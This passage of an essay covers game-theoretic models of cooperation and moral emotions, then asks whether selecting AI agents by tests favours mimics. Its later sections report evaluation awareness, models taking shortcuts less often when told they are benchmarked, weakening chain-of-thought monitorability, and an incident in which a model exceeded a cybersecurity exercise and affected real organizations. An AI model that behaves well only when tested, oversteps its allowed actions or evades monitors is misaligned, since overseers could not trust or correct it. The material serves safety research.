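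A signal can remove a lot of uncertainty about an opponent without helping anyone avoid defectors. Suppose eight programs come from four companies, and each company makes one program that always cooperates and one that always defects. Learning which company made the opponent removes two thirds of the uncertainty about its identity, well above the 48% that was enough in the simulations. But whichever company made it, the opponent is still as likely to defect as to cooperate.

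Black-box testing, which means observing what a program does without reading its code, can fail in the same way. It can deter cheating only if a program can't distinguish the tests from the real game. Otherwise, Ann's program can pass every test Ben runs, however many, and then defect. TitForTatBot, for example, only tests how its opponent treats an unconditional cooperator. Another of the eight programs, OBot, cooperates only with programs that cooperate with everyone, even defectors, so it passes this test, then defects against TitForTatBot and gets 3.

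In Frank's commitment theory, no one can detect a person who switches from being honest to perfectly mimicking honesty. Honest people therefore need their faces to reveal something about whether they will keep a promise. Revealing other things, such as fear or boredom, doesn't help them.

### A single number

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) reduced the signal to one number that measures how differently the two programs make the decision at hand. In their simplest example, each player chooses a threshold, and the player's program cooperates if the measured difference is no greater than that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1.

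If Ann and Ben both choose a threshold of 1, their programs always cooperate and each player gets 2. If Ann lowers hers to 0.9 to defect a little more often, the gap between their thresholds becomes 0.1. Her program then cooperates when the error is at most 0.8, which happens 80% of the time, and Ben's cooperates when the error is at most 0.9, which happens 90% of the time. Ann gets 3 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9, which is 0.1 less than before. Lowering her threshold makes her program less similar to Ben's, so his cooperates less often too. This deters her as long as cooperating gives the other player at least twice what the cooperator gives up.

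With a suitably chosen measure of difference, players who see only that one number can sustain every outcome they could with fully readable code, including lopsided ones. But Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that in symmetric games like the prisoner's dilemma, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if the measure treats them alike, is lowest for exact copies and meets one further condition. Readable code allowed Ann to get 2.6 while Ben got 0.2, so coarser information can sometimes lead to a fairer result.

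Learning to use such a signal is harder. Oesterheld and colleagues had pairs of neural networks take turns adapting to each other in a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, and the networks usually ended up defecting. Rewarding similarity helps a player only if the other player does it too, so the networks were unlikely to discover it by small steps. When the researchers first trained each network to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs reached partial cooperation. The average payoff was a little over halfway between the mutual defection payoff and the full cooperation payoff.

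A similarity score is useful only if it reflects how the players will act in the game itself. An agent could exploit it by matching its opponent in everything the score measures and differing only in the decision to defect. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that language models take little account of this risk. They gave nine models a score for their similarity to the opponent in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Six of the models always defected at a score of 0% and switched to full cooperation between 60% and 80%, while GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score.

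In a further test, Kundu and colleagues told models that the scores came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognized that the scores were meaningless but still sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

The models also overestimated how similar they were to each other. Their answers to a very difficult exam differed so much that they almost always defected when told the actual rate of agreement. When they instead judged similarity themselves from another model's answers and reasoning, they gave high scores and cooperated much more. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate deployed agents with fabricated scores, which would be easier than building a convincing mimic.

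### Leaked decisions

A signal can also reveal a decision instead of a disposition. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, imagine two firms, each considering whether to sue the other. Each firm has to discuss the plan with its board, and the discussion may leak. Suppose that suing gains a firm 1 and being sued loses it 3, which gives the same incentives as the standard prisoner's dilemma. Suppose also that a firm expects the other to sue only if it hears of the first firm's plan to sue. The first firm should then hold back if it thinks the chance of a leak is above one third. Halpern and Pass suggest that visible guilt could be the leak when the players are people.

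*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) applies this idea to cooperation in experiments. Let q be the chance that the other player cooperates if nothing leaks, and a the chance that he notices a plan to defect and defects in response. With the standard payoffs, cooperating earns 3q − 1 on average and defecting earns 3q(1 − a), so cooperating is better if 3aq > 1. If 74% of people cooperate, as in Frank's experiment with students, a has to be above 45%.

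A player's choice depends only on their own estimate of these chances, so people may cooperate because they overestimate how easy they are to read. Capraro and Halpern argue that people carry the habit of feeling visible into anonymous laboratory games, citing experiments by Gilovich and colleagues in which liars overestimated how detectable their lies were. An exaggerated fear of exposure could then partly replace a conscience. But selection depends on the true chance of exposure. If that chance is only 10% and everyone else cooperates, a defector averages 2.7 while a fearful cooperator gets 2.

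Rationality alone doesn't determine what translucent players will do. Halpern and Pass show that if players may hold any belief about how others would react, even a shared belief in everyone's rationality rules out a strategy only when its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other strategy. Cooperating can earn as much as 2 and defecting as little as 0, so rational players may do either.

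This kind of transparency deters cheating only if the leak reaches the other player before he has to move. A cheat can avoid detection by deciding at the last moment or by letting a false plan leak.

### Motives inferred from behavior

When agents have no access to each other's code or intentions, they have to work out motives from past actions. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) models such an agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values another agent's payoff in proportion to the probability that the other shares its motives. If helping lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, it helps when that probability is above one third. The probability starts at 50%, so the agent begins by helping, and it updates the probability after every action it sees.

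The agent also considers what the other agent had reason to believe. If Alice refuses to help Bob without provocation, he concludes that she is probably selfish. If she refuses just after he refused to help her, she may have been retaliating, so her refusal is weaker evidence that she is selfish.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had these reciprocators compete with selfish agents and unconditional altruists in games whose costs and benefits changed every time. When interactions were private, reciprocators became the most common type if each pair interacted at least three times. When agents met only once, reciprocators still did well if enough encounters were public.

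Cooperation could also survive when more than 20% of actions were unintended, provided that enough other agents were watching. But when observers misperceived 7.5% or more of actions, the selfish agents won. This is probably because everyone sees the same accident, whereas a misperception leaves observers with different opinions of the same agent. Each assumes that the others saw what it saw, so a justified refusal to help can look selfish.

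Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues write that a reciprocator's behavior is a signal that "cannot be faked or imitated without adopting it". An agent has to give something away to appear generous, but the selfish agents in these simulations never try, because they choose whatever earns most in the current encounter. They usually reveal themselves after a few rounds.

A patient egoist would be harder to catch. He could do eight favors, giving up 1 and getting 3 back each time, and then run off with the 30 that his partner entrusts to him. Until then he would have acted exactly as a reciprocator would, so his partner could not predict the betrayal from his record.

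## Would agents with readable code have any use for moral emotions?

Anyone who could read the patient egoist's program would find the betrayal in it and not entrust him with the 30. People look for evidence of each other's feelings partly because they have no code to inspect. Agents with readable code may be able to earn trust without caring about anyone. Whether selection would still give them some concern for others depends on how many different situations they face and how much of a burden it is to have a separate rule for each.

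### The work a feeling does

In the commitment theory, an emotion such as guilt or anger binds a person's later choices, shows others that it has done so, and moves the person to punish cheats. A readable program can do all of this without any concern for the other player. Suppose the trustee's program is written to share whatever the truster's money grows into. The truster reads it and hands over the money, and both players get 2, even if the trustee's owner is entirely selfish. In the ultimatum game, an instruction to reject anything under $4 works like a temper the proposer can see. If a low offer arrives anyway, the program loses as much by refusing it as an angry person would.

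The program binds its owner only if he can't replace it after the truster has read it, and only if the code she reads is the code that runs. An agent that can rewrite itself still has a commitment problem unless its code also prevents the rewriting.

Feelings can give an agent some guidance in situations that nobody listed in advance, an advantage that doesn't show in these examples. An instruction to share covers only the trust game, and is no help if the truster hands over too much by mistake or asks for her money back early. A trustee who would feel bad about cheating her has some guidance in those cases too.

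### Substitutes for kindness

In *Niceness is unnatural*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2022) argued that kindness is only one way to serve the purpose it served for our ancestors. He was responding to the hope that AI systems trained among other agents might come to care about them, as people do. On that view, sociopaths haven't taken over because people can spot someone who wants a deal without caring about them, and anyone they spot does worse. Really caring about others, in a way they can verify, is therefore useful in many circumstances. An AI that developed under similar pressures might not share human tastes in art or humor, but it might still want to cooperate.

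The experiments on detecting cooperators give this view only modest support, but Soares accepts that kindness was useful, presumably because it helped our ancestors form alliances and made it easier for others to trust them. He objects that an agent could get these benefits in other ways, such as being easy to read, having a reputation for honesty and a record to match, or immediately merging with potential allies.

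Being easy to read is enough in the trust game, as the sharing program shows. A record of honesty is weaker evidence, since the patient egoist had a perfect one until the end, but partners can use it without seeing any code. Merging goes furthest, because if two agents replace themselves with a single successor that pursues both sets of goals, neither is left to cheat the other. The successor does something close to caring, because it pursues what each of them wanted. But each agent would merge only if it gained by doing so, so agents with nothing to contribute would have no influence on the successor's goals.

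These substitutes wouldn't necessarily displace kindness. An agent that already cares about its partners and benefits from their trust may gain nothing by switching to another method. The argument is strongest for agents that, unlike our ancestors, have the substitutes from the start, such as programs with readable code.

Soares also argues that a mind could partly adopt its partners' goals without being kind in any sense that humans would recognize. It might differ from humans in how many of those goals it adopts, how quickly it loses patience, and which sorts of cheating it objects to. Human empathy may also depend on a quirk of the brain. If people use the same machinery to understand others as to understand themselves, imagining someone else's pain can easily cause pain. An AI built differently might respond to the same training without developing any empathy.

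Several people who replied to Soares agreed that kindness is unlikely to appear by default but thought this mattered less than he did, because designers don't have to repeat human evolution. Designers can study how social feelings work in people today and build something similar, or something better suited to a machine. This is a reasonable answer to the point about ancestry, but somebody would still have to build in the kindness on purpose, and researchers would first have to find out how it works.

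### Would kindness survive reflection?

An agent that acquired some kindness might later remove it. Soares imagines an AI that is kind when it thinks about particular people but reaches harsher conclusions when it thinks about game theory in the abstract. If it noticed the conflict, it might decide that the game theory is right, discard its kindness and use other tools for the same purpose. Similarly, if its kindness responded only to people it could see, it might resolve the inconsistency by caring about nobody instead of everybody. He compares this to a person who enjoys sneering at rivals but has a slight doubt about it. With enough reflection, the person can side with the doubt even though the pleasure is much stronger.

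The best reply is that an agent judges a proposed change to its values by the values it has now. Suppose a trustee counts each unit of the truster's payoff as worth half a unit of his own. Sharing is worth 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 to him, and keeping the money is worth 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. If he removed his concern for her, he would keep the money, which is worse by his present values, so he has a reason not to remove it.

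Guilt doesn't protect itself in the same way. Suppose another trustee cares only about his own payoff and comfort, and that cheating would make him feel as bad as losing 1.5. He shares, because 2 is more than 3 − 1.5. But if he could secretly get rid of the guilt, he would keep the money and be better off with 3. Only the risk that the truster would see the change and walk away gives him a reason to keep his conscience. So reflection threatens a conscience based on discomfort more than one based on concern for the other person.

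This reply assumes that the concern is part of the judgment. In Soares's example, the agent's kindness operates in only some kinds of thinking, so the outcome depends on which kind produces the decision. His argument is therefore strongest for the period before an agent endorses its kindness as one of its own goals. Neither side has shown how long that period would last or how likely an agent is to get through it, and some respondents wanted experiments rather than more argument.

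### When agents can ignore each other's feelings

In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (2022), Anthony DiGiovanni, Nicolas Macé and Jesse Clifton use a mathematical model to make part of this dispute more precise. They ask whether concern for others can survive when agents may also commit to a fixed action.

Two players each choose a level of effort. If one chooses a and the other chooses b, the first gets

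a(κb + m − a).

The number κ (kappa) measures how each player's effort affects the other's payoff, and it is positive when effort helps and negative when it harms. The number m sets the scale, and it is 12 in the examples below. An agent may also care about the other's payoff, valuing each unit of it at α units of its own. A positive α is altruism, and a negative α is spite. Everyone can see everyone's α, and each pair plays a Nash equilibrium given their preferences.

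Suppose κ = 0.5. Two selfish agents each choose an effort of 8 and get 64. If an altruist with α = 1/3 meets a selfish agent, the altruist chooses about 8.7. The selfish agent anticipates this and raises its own effort to about 8.2, because its effort is worth more when the other agent's effort is higher. The altruist gets 64.3, slightly more than selfish agents get from one another, so altruism spreads. Once everyone is an altruist, each chooses 9 and gets 67.5, while a lone selfish agent among them gets 66.9.

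If κ = −0.5, the same mechanism produces spite. An agent with α = −0.2 works harder than a selfish one, and a selfish partner who sees this works less. The spiteful agent gets 23.1 and its partner 22.4, whereas two selfish agents would get 23.0 each. But when everyone is spiteful, nobody works less and they all get 22.5. The visibly overconfident sellers described earlier became poorer in much the same way.

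The economist Alex Possajennikov showed in 2000 that the stable value of α in this game is κ/(2 − κ), which gives 1/3 and −0.2 here.

| | Two selfish agents | Two agents with the stable α | Best equal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **κ = 0.5** | 8 each, for 64 | 9 each, for 67.5 | 12 each, for 72 |
| **κ = −0.5** | 4.8 each, for 23.0 | 5 each, for 22.5 | 4 each, for 24 |

These results assume that every agent responds to what the others want. DiGiovanni and colleagues add agents that choose a fixed level of effort and ignore the other player. When κ = −0.5, spiteful agents can't spread among agents fixed at 4.8, because a spiteful agent gets a slightly lower payoff against a fixed agent than another fixed agent does.

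If κ = 0.5, an agent fixed at 9 gets 67.5 against an altruist, the same as altruists get against one another. Altruists therefore can't keep such agents out, though the newcomers do no better than the altruists. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove for a general class of games that populations with concern for others and populations with fixed selfish play can both prevent newcomers from doing better than residents. Neither is evolutionarily stable, so visibility no longer makes concern for others the only possible result of selection.

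Unlike a fixed agent, an altruist has to work out a response to each partner. If this lowers the altruist's fitness even slightly, agents fixed at 9 no longer tie with altruists but do better, and they spread. But an agent fixed at 8.25 gets about 68.1 when paired with one fixed at 9, so the level of effort starts to fall. It stops only at 8, where nobody can gain by choosing differently and everyone gets 64 again. The proof shows that fixed selfish play is then the only stable outcome, however small the loss of fitness.

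According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, complexity costs also stop the secret handshake, because mutants who use it must treat one another differently from everyone else. But this protection may be slight. With κ = 0.5, mutants could choose 12 with one another, for a payoff of 72, and 8 with everyone else. If telling the two apart lowered their payoff by 0.01, they would still do better than everyone else once they made up more than about 0.125% of the population. Checking whether two texts are identical is also one of the simplest things a program can do.

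### Many games and one value

Fixed agents lose their advantage when they face many games, because they need a separate number for each one. An agent that cares about others to some fixed degree can use the same α in every game and work out its best response. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated this with populations of ten agents that played two versions of the effort game. They subtracted a small amount of fitness for each number an agent stored and a much smaller amount for the ability to work out a best response.

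Suppose agents play the game with κ = 0.5 half the time and the game with κ = −0.5 the other half. Against selfish agents who adjust to their partners, the best fixed choices are about 8.6 and 5.1 respectively. These choices earn an average of about 0.19 more per game than selfish agents earn from one another, so an agent that stores both numbers does better unless the penalty for storing the second is about 0.19 or more. The simulations fit this rough calculation. In the units used here, a penalty of about 0.22 per number was enough for agents with a single α to take over in all five mixtures the researchers tested at that level. Each game made up at least a tenth of encounters in those mixtures. When one game was almost never played, agents with a single fixed action took over instead.

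That charge is 150 times the charge for working out a best response, and DiGiovanni and colleagues admit it may look unrealistically large. They defend it by distinguishing the one-time effort of developing a general ability from the continuing effort of learning special rules and recognizing when each applies. The charge is also only about half a percent of what the agents earn, so the assumption seems less demanding than it would from the ratio alone.

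Which value takes over depends on the mixture of games. When the two games were equally common, agents became mildly altruistic, probably because more is at stake in the game where effort helps. In another pair of games, effort was slightly helpful in one (κ = 0.05) and very harmful in the other (κ = −0.75). Agents became spiteful once the harmful game made up about a tenth of their encounters, and their spite hardly changed as it became more common. With the signs reversed, a small share of very helpful games made them altruistic. An agent with a single value therefore applies the attitude it needs in the most intense games to the milder ones too.

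DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that AI agents trained together may develop such values too, because training methods often penalize complexity. But a large language model already stores many special cases, so one more may add very little complexity. The result would then depend on whether training makes general solutions easier to find, which their model doesn't cover.

Selection might not settle on one value. Cheikbossian and Peña (2026), in *Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game*, study a game in which people contribute to a common good and differ in how much weight they give to others' payoffs. They find that a population with one shared preference can split into groups with different ones, a process called evolutionary branching.

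### Rules that are general but not kind

Programs that can read each other have an option that this model leaves out. With κ = 0.5, a program could choose 12 if it finds that the other program will also choose 12, and otherwise choose 8. Two such programs get 72 each, more than the altruists' 67.5. Anyone who submits a program that does something else gets at most 64. When κ = −0.5, a program could choose 4 if the other will also choose 4, and otherwise choose 4.8. Two such programs get 24 each and avoid the losses from spite.

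A rule like this needs its own numbers for each game, so complexity penalties disfavor it too. But a program could calculate the numbers itself. For example, it might find the best outcome that gives both players the same amount, do its part if the other program will do the same, and play selfishly otherwise. This rule is as general as altruism, and it uses the other player's payoff only to set the terms of the deal. Complexity penalties therefore favor agents with a general rule, which could be concern for others but could equally be a method of bargaining.

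Altruism also has its own weakness as a general value, since no fixed degree of it works in every game. Wang and Wu found this in a model where people choose their partners and give another's payoff a fixed weight, between none and the weight they give their own. These people can get stuck in inefficient arrangements just as selfish people can.

Conditional rules take effort to run, however, and this can eliminate them. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026) studies agents who cooperate conditionally and punish defectors. When only they and unconditional defectors are present, their share of the population, z, grows whenever

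−Bz² + Az − (γ + d)

is positive. Here d is what an agent loses by running the more complicated rule, and A, B and γ are fixed by the rest of the model. With the invented values A = 1, B = 1 and γ = 0.09, and no cost of complexity, the punishers spread once they exceed 10% of the population, and they settle at 90%. If d is 0.07, they need 20% to get started and settle at 80%. If d is above 0.16, they die out from any starting point. A simple value might survive where a complicated rule of this kind would not.

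### The same behavior from different goals

In the effort game, an altruist with α = 1/3 and an agent fixed at 9 behave identically when they meet, although the altruist values the other's payoff and the fixed agent values nothing. Even α describes only a goal. An agent could give weight to someone's payoff without feeling sympathy, just as a thermostat regulates the temperature without feeling cold. In people, goals and feelings usually come together, so it is easy to assume that one implies the other. We can't infer from these models whether a program that keeps its promises feels anything.

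The difference between the goals becomes visible when the situation changes. Suppose κ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 without warning, so that each player's effort helps the other much more:

| Both players | Effort after the change | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 9 | 9 | 91.8 |
| Selfish, but able to adjust | 10 | 100 |
| Using the rule written for the old game | 12 | 115.2 |
| Altruists with α = 1/3 | 12.9 | 121.2 |
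| Using the general bargaining rule | 30 | 180 |

The altruists handle the new game better than agents with a rule written for the old one. They do worse than agents with the general bargaining rule, but that rule works only if each program can establish what the other will do. Altruism doesn't require this, so it may be more useful when agents can read each other's goals but can't predict each other's exact moves.

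Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, distinguish agents that punish to deter from vengeful agents that want wrongdoers to suffer. Both kinds can make a threat credible, and they may act alike while the threat works. Once punishment can no longer deter anyone, only a vengeful agent still wants to punish. A program with a binding instruction to retaliate might also punish then, but its designer could write limits into the instruction.

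Training may not reveal which kind it has produced. Macé and colleagues give the example of agents that respond to a single defection by never cooperating again. If this threat works perfectly, nobody defects during training, so the agents never carry it out and are never penalized for excessive harshness. A general desire to punish may also be simpler to learn than a calculation of how much punishment is useful. People seem to have a similar problem. According to a review that Macé and colleagues cite, people taking revenge don't consciously consider deterrence and sometimes act in ways that make no sense as deterrence.

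Vengefulness and spite can also make an agent prefer a conflict that leaves both sides worse off. Suppose an agent gives its opponent's payoff a weight of α = −0.2, and a conflict would lower its own payoff by 1 and its opponent's by 10. The conflict is then worth −1 + 2 = 1 to the agent. Macé and colleagues propose, among other remedies, selecting AI models by how well they do rather than by whether they beat other models, since ranking them against one another rewards harming a rival. They note that an agent whose opponents see it as less spiteful may get worse deals, but they expect this effect to be small.

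### Parties with nothing to offer

General values and conditional rules differ most in how they treat those who can neither return a favor nor retaliate. Such parties benefit from an agent's general values only if those values are kind. Suppose an agent can give up 1 to provide 3 to one of them. A conditional cooperator has no reason to help, but an agent whose α is above 1/3 would help. A spiteful agent with α = −0.2, however, would give up as much as 0.6 to take 3 from the same harmless party, whom a conditional punisher would leave alone.

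Some theories of rational choice let agents consider how their decisions are linked to those of others who reason similarly. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares says that people commonly mistake agents who follow such theories for being friendly to one another. One of his examples is the suggestion that an AI with no interest in people would leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons.

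A very small amount of real concern might be enough to protect the weak, and selection would remove it only slowly. If a type spends one millionth of its resources on parties who can't repay it and is otherwise identical to its rivals, its numbers relative to theirs take about 700,000 generations to halve. Critics of Soares added that people already spend more than a millionth of their resources on weaker creatures, and that current AI systems learn from human writing and from training that rewards them for seeming kind. Soares replied that an agent could try to give weak parties what they want in many ways, most of which would not be good for them. Others pointed out that people spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them.

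Larger amounts of concern are more vulnerable to selection. An agent that always helps the powerless could add a clause that limits its help to those who can respond, which would raise its payoff by 1 in every encounter with someone powerless. If the added complexity lowered its average payoff by 0.01 per encounter, selection would favor the clause whenever more than one encounter in a hundred was with someone powerless. Concern for the powerless would therefore be most likely to last where agents seldom met them.

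## What would be selected if humans could not read AI agents?

If an agent's program contained a rule to help only those who can retaliate, anyone able to read the program would see the rule. Humans can't read current AI agents this way, because a language model consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand and whose effects nobody can fully trace. People therefore choose among agents mainly by their behavior. As a result, they can be just as likely to choose an agent that behaves well only when somebody is testing it as a trustworthy one.

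### What does the selecting?

Several processes decide which AI agents become common, and each responds to different evidence.

| Process | What it responds to | How it differs from biological evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Training updates | The score an output gets, and sometimes the score its written reasoning gets | It adjusts one model step by step, and nothing reproduces |
| Developers choosing among models | Test results, incidents and some evidence from inside the model | People choose from a few candidates, with foresight |
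| Users choosing among products | Price, usefulness and whatever conduct they notice | Their money supports a model but doesn't copy it, and rival companies can imitate it |
| Competition among deployed agents | Whatever brings an agent more money, computing power or copies | The difference is smallest if agents copy themselves without supervision |

Training is the process least like natural selection. It adjusts a model's parameters to make outputs that scored well more likely. Unlike mutations, which are random, each training update follows a calculation of which changes would raise the score. That calculation uses the model's internal workings, but only accounts for how they affect the score. If real concern for others and a good imitation of it would score the same, the result depends on which one training reaches more easily.

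The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI development will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which are that individuals differ, some differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring inherit them. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, so Hendrycks expects it to produce selfish AI. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that these conditions are minimal and that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the standard biological case, parents pass small random changes to their offspring, whereas AI developers make large changes on purpose, borrow from competitors and sometimes start again from scratch.

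Boudry and Friederich compare the selection of AI systems to domestication. Breeders can choose to breed docile animals, so even intense competition need not favor aggressive ones. This is a good answer to the claim that selection must make AI selfish. But breeders can select only for what they can see. A breeder who judges dogs by how they behave in front of him will breed from a dog that steals food only when its owner has left the room. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be very dangerous if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

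Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, expects the opposite of Hendrycks, because evolving AI systems would face the same pressure to cooperate as living things. In his example, a hunter with plenty of food shares it with one who has none. The food she gives away is worth little to her, and the other hunter later saves her life by sharing in return. A hunter who doesn't share starves when she runs out of food. By this argument, AI agents have a reason to cooperate with anyone who may be able to help them later, which includes humans only as long as humans have something to offer.

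### When only tests are visible

Suppose developers keep or discard agents on test results alone. Some agents are trustworthy everywhere, while mimics recognize every test and behave well only then. If x is the share of trustworthy agents, and the two types' fitnesses are T and M, the replicator equation is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(T − M).

Both types pass every test, so T equals M and x does not change. The number of trustworthy agents then depends on what training happened to produce and on chance. In models of hidden preferences, a similar result holds for a conscience that never affects anyone's earnings.

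Small differences can break the tie. Suppose 1% of an agent's tasks are tests, a mimic recognizes 90% of them, and failing one lowers its fitness by 100 because developers withdraw it. Tests then lower a mimic's fitness by 0.01 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.1 per task on average. Suppose also that cheating on a real task raises its fitness by 0.1 because users mistake its shortcuts for fast work. If it wrongly suspects a test in a fifth of real tasks and doesn't cheat on those, it gains about 0.08 per task on average. This is less than it loses from tests, so trustworthy agents spread. Mimics spread instead if they recognize more than about 92% of tests. At 95%, for example, they lose only 0.05 per task.

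A perfect test record is also less informative when mimics are good at recognizing tests. This table assumes that half of all agents are trustworthy to begin with:

| Chance that a mimic recognizes a test | Chance that it passes 100 tests | Chance that an agent with 100 passes is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | over 99.99% |
| 99% | 37% | 73% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 52% |

Even these figures are too optimistic if the tests resemble one another. A mimic that recognizes tests by a feature all 100 share will pass every one, so developers learn little more from 100 tests than from one. If mimics recognize every test, adding more doesn't help, as with the undetectable deviations described earlier.

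Developers can still get good behavior from a calculating agent they can't read if the agent can't tell which situations are tests. Suppose it would lose 100 by failing a test and gain 1 by cheating in real use. It then does best to behave whenever it thinks the chance of a test is above about 1%. An agent that always suspected a test would always behave well, like the man who never takes the $10 because somebody might be watching. But this protection weakens as the gain from cheating grows. If the agent could gain 1,000,000 by cheating and still lost only 100 by failing a test, it would behave only if it were more than 99.99% sure that it was being tested.

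### How readable are current systems?

Current models are partly transparent to humans. Besides watching what a model does, people can read its chain of thought (the text in which it works through a problem) and examine its activations (the numbers it computes internally).

The chain of thought is becoming less informative. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by AISI's Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews and concluded that the foundations of human oversight would probably erode unless somebody intervened. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make models monitorable were weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the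 institute had expected.

One reason is that models now write down less of their reasoning. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models it had tested before was about 6 minutes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports Google DeepMind's view that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models but that the model's reasoning remains "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". However, *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that even a legible chain of thought need not match the computation that produced the answer, and that some companies show outsiders only a summary of it.

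Training can make this worse if it rewards harmless-looking reasoning, because models will learn to produce that reasoning whether or not they behave better. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot", and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such pressure could make the chain of thought harder to monitor. Developers can train a model's expression separately from its conduct, sometimes without meaning to, whereas Frank's defenders argued that honest faces are hard to fake because one emotional mechanism produces both the cooperation and the expression.

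Activations are harder to fake, but nobody can yet read them as FairBot reads code. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work and now favors research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons include the need to catch and explain misbehavior in current models, and the concern that their written reasoning will reveal less and less of their thinking. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Translating activations into ordinary language is proving feasible, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. Anthropic trains Claude to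 do some of this translation, so researchers also need a way to check that Claude translates accurately.

Models also increasingly consider whether someone is testing them. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests. That figure alone doesn't show that the model is a mimic, because it could consider the possibility without believing it. And if it wondered about tests just as often in real use, it would have no better idea of when it could safely misbehave. To judge whether it is a mimic, we would need to know how much better than chance it can tell tests from real use, and whether it then acts differently.

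There is some evidence that models act differently when they think they are being tested. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for cases in which a model internally treated a situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts in its behavioral audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how the choices changed, so readers can't tell whether awareness of the test made the model behave better or worse.

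In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong contributor, peralice (2026), gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by taking an illegitimate shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The drop in Fable 5.2 is what one would expect from a mimic, but the line may also have worked as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome. The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

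AISI and Anthropic have run into the same difficulty with a real incident. In the summer of 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because they were better trained or because they were aware of being tested. Both explanations predict good behavior in tests that models can recognize, so more of these tests can't settle the disagreement.

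METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, examined the claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes.

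So METR's reassurance rests on what the models cannot do, and it will stop holding as they become more capable. It provides little evidence about which dispositions training has selected. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on the tests.

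### Would an emotion-like state bind a model?

If a model's disposition doesn't show in tests, it might show in an internal state that works like guilt or sympathy. Anthropic observes that all modern language models sometimes act as though they have emotions, and its interpretability team has studied emotion concepts inside a model and what they do. Another Anthropic study describes an internal workspace holding thoughts that don't appear in the model's output. A state resembling guilt could therefore be active without appearing in the text, and an apology in the text is weak evidence of such a state.

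In the commitment theory, guilt has to change what someone does when tempted, so an internal state that only made a model write more apologetically would not qualify. Researchers could test whether a state does more than that by suppressing it and leaving the situation unchanged. Suppose a model cheats in 30% of runs and apologizes in most of them. If suppressing the state removes the apologies but the model still cheats 30% of the time, the state affected only what the model wrote. If cheating rises to 60%, the state had been restraining it.

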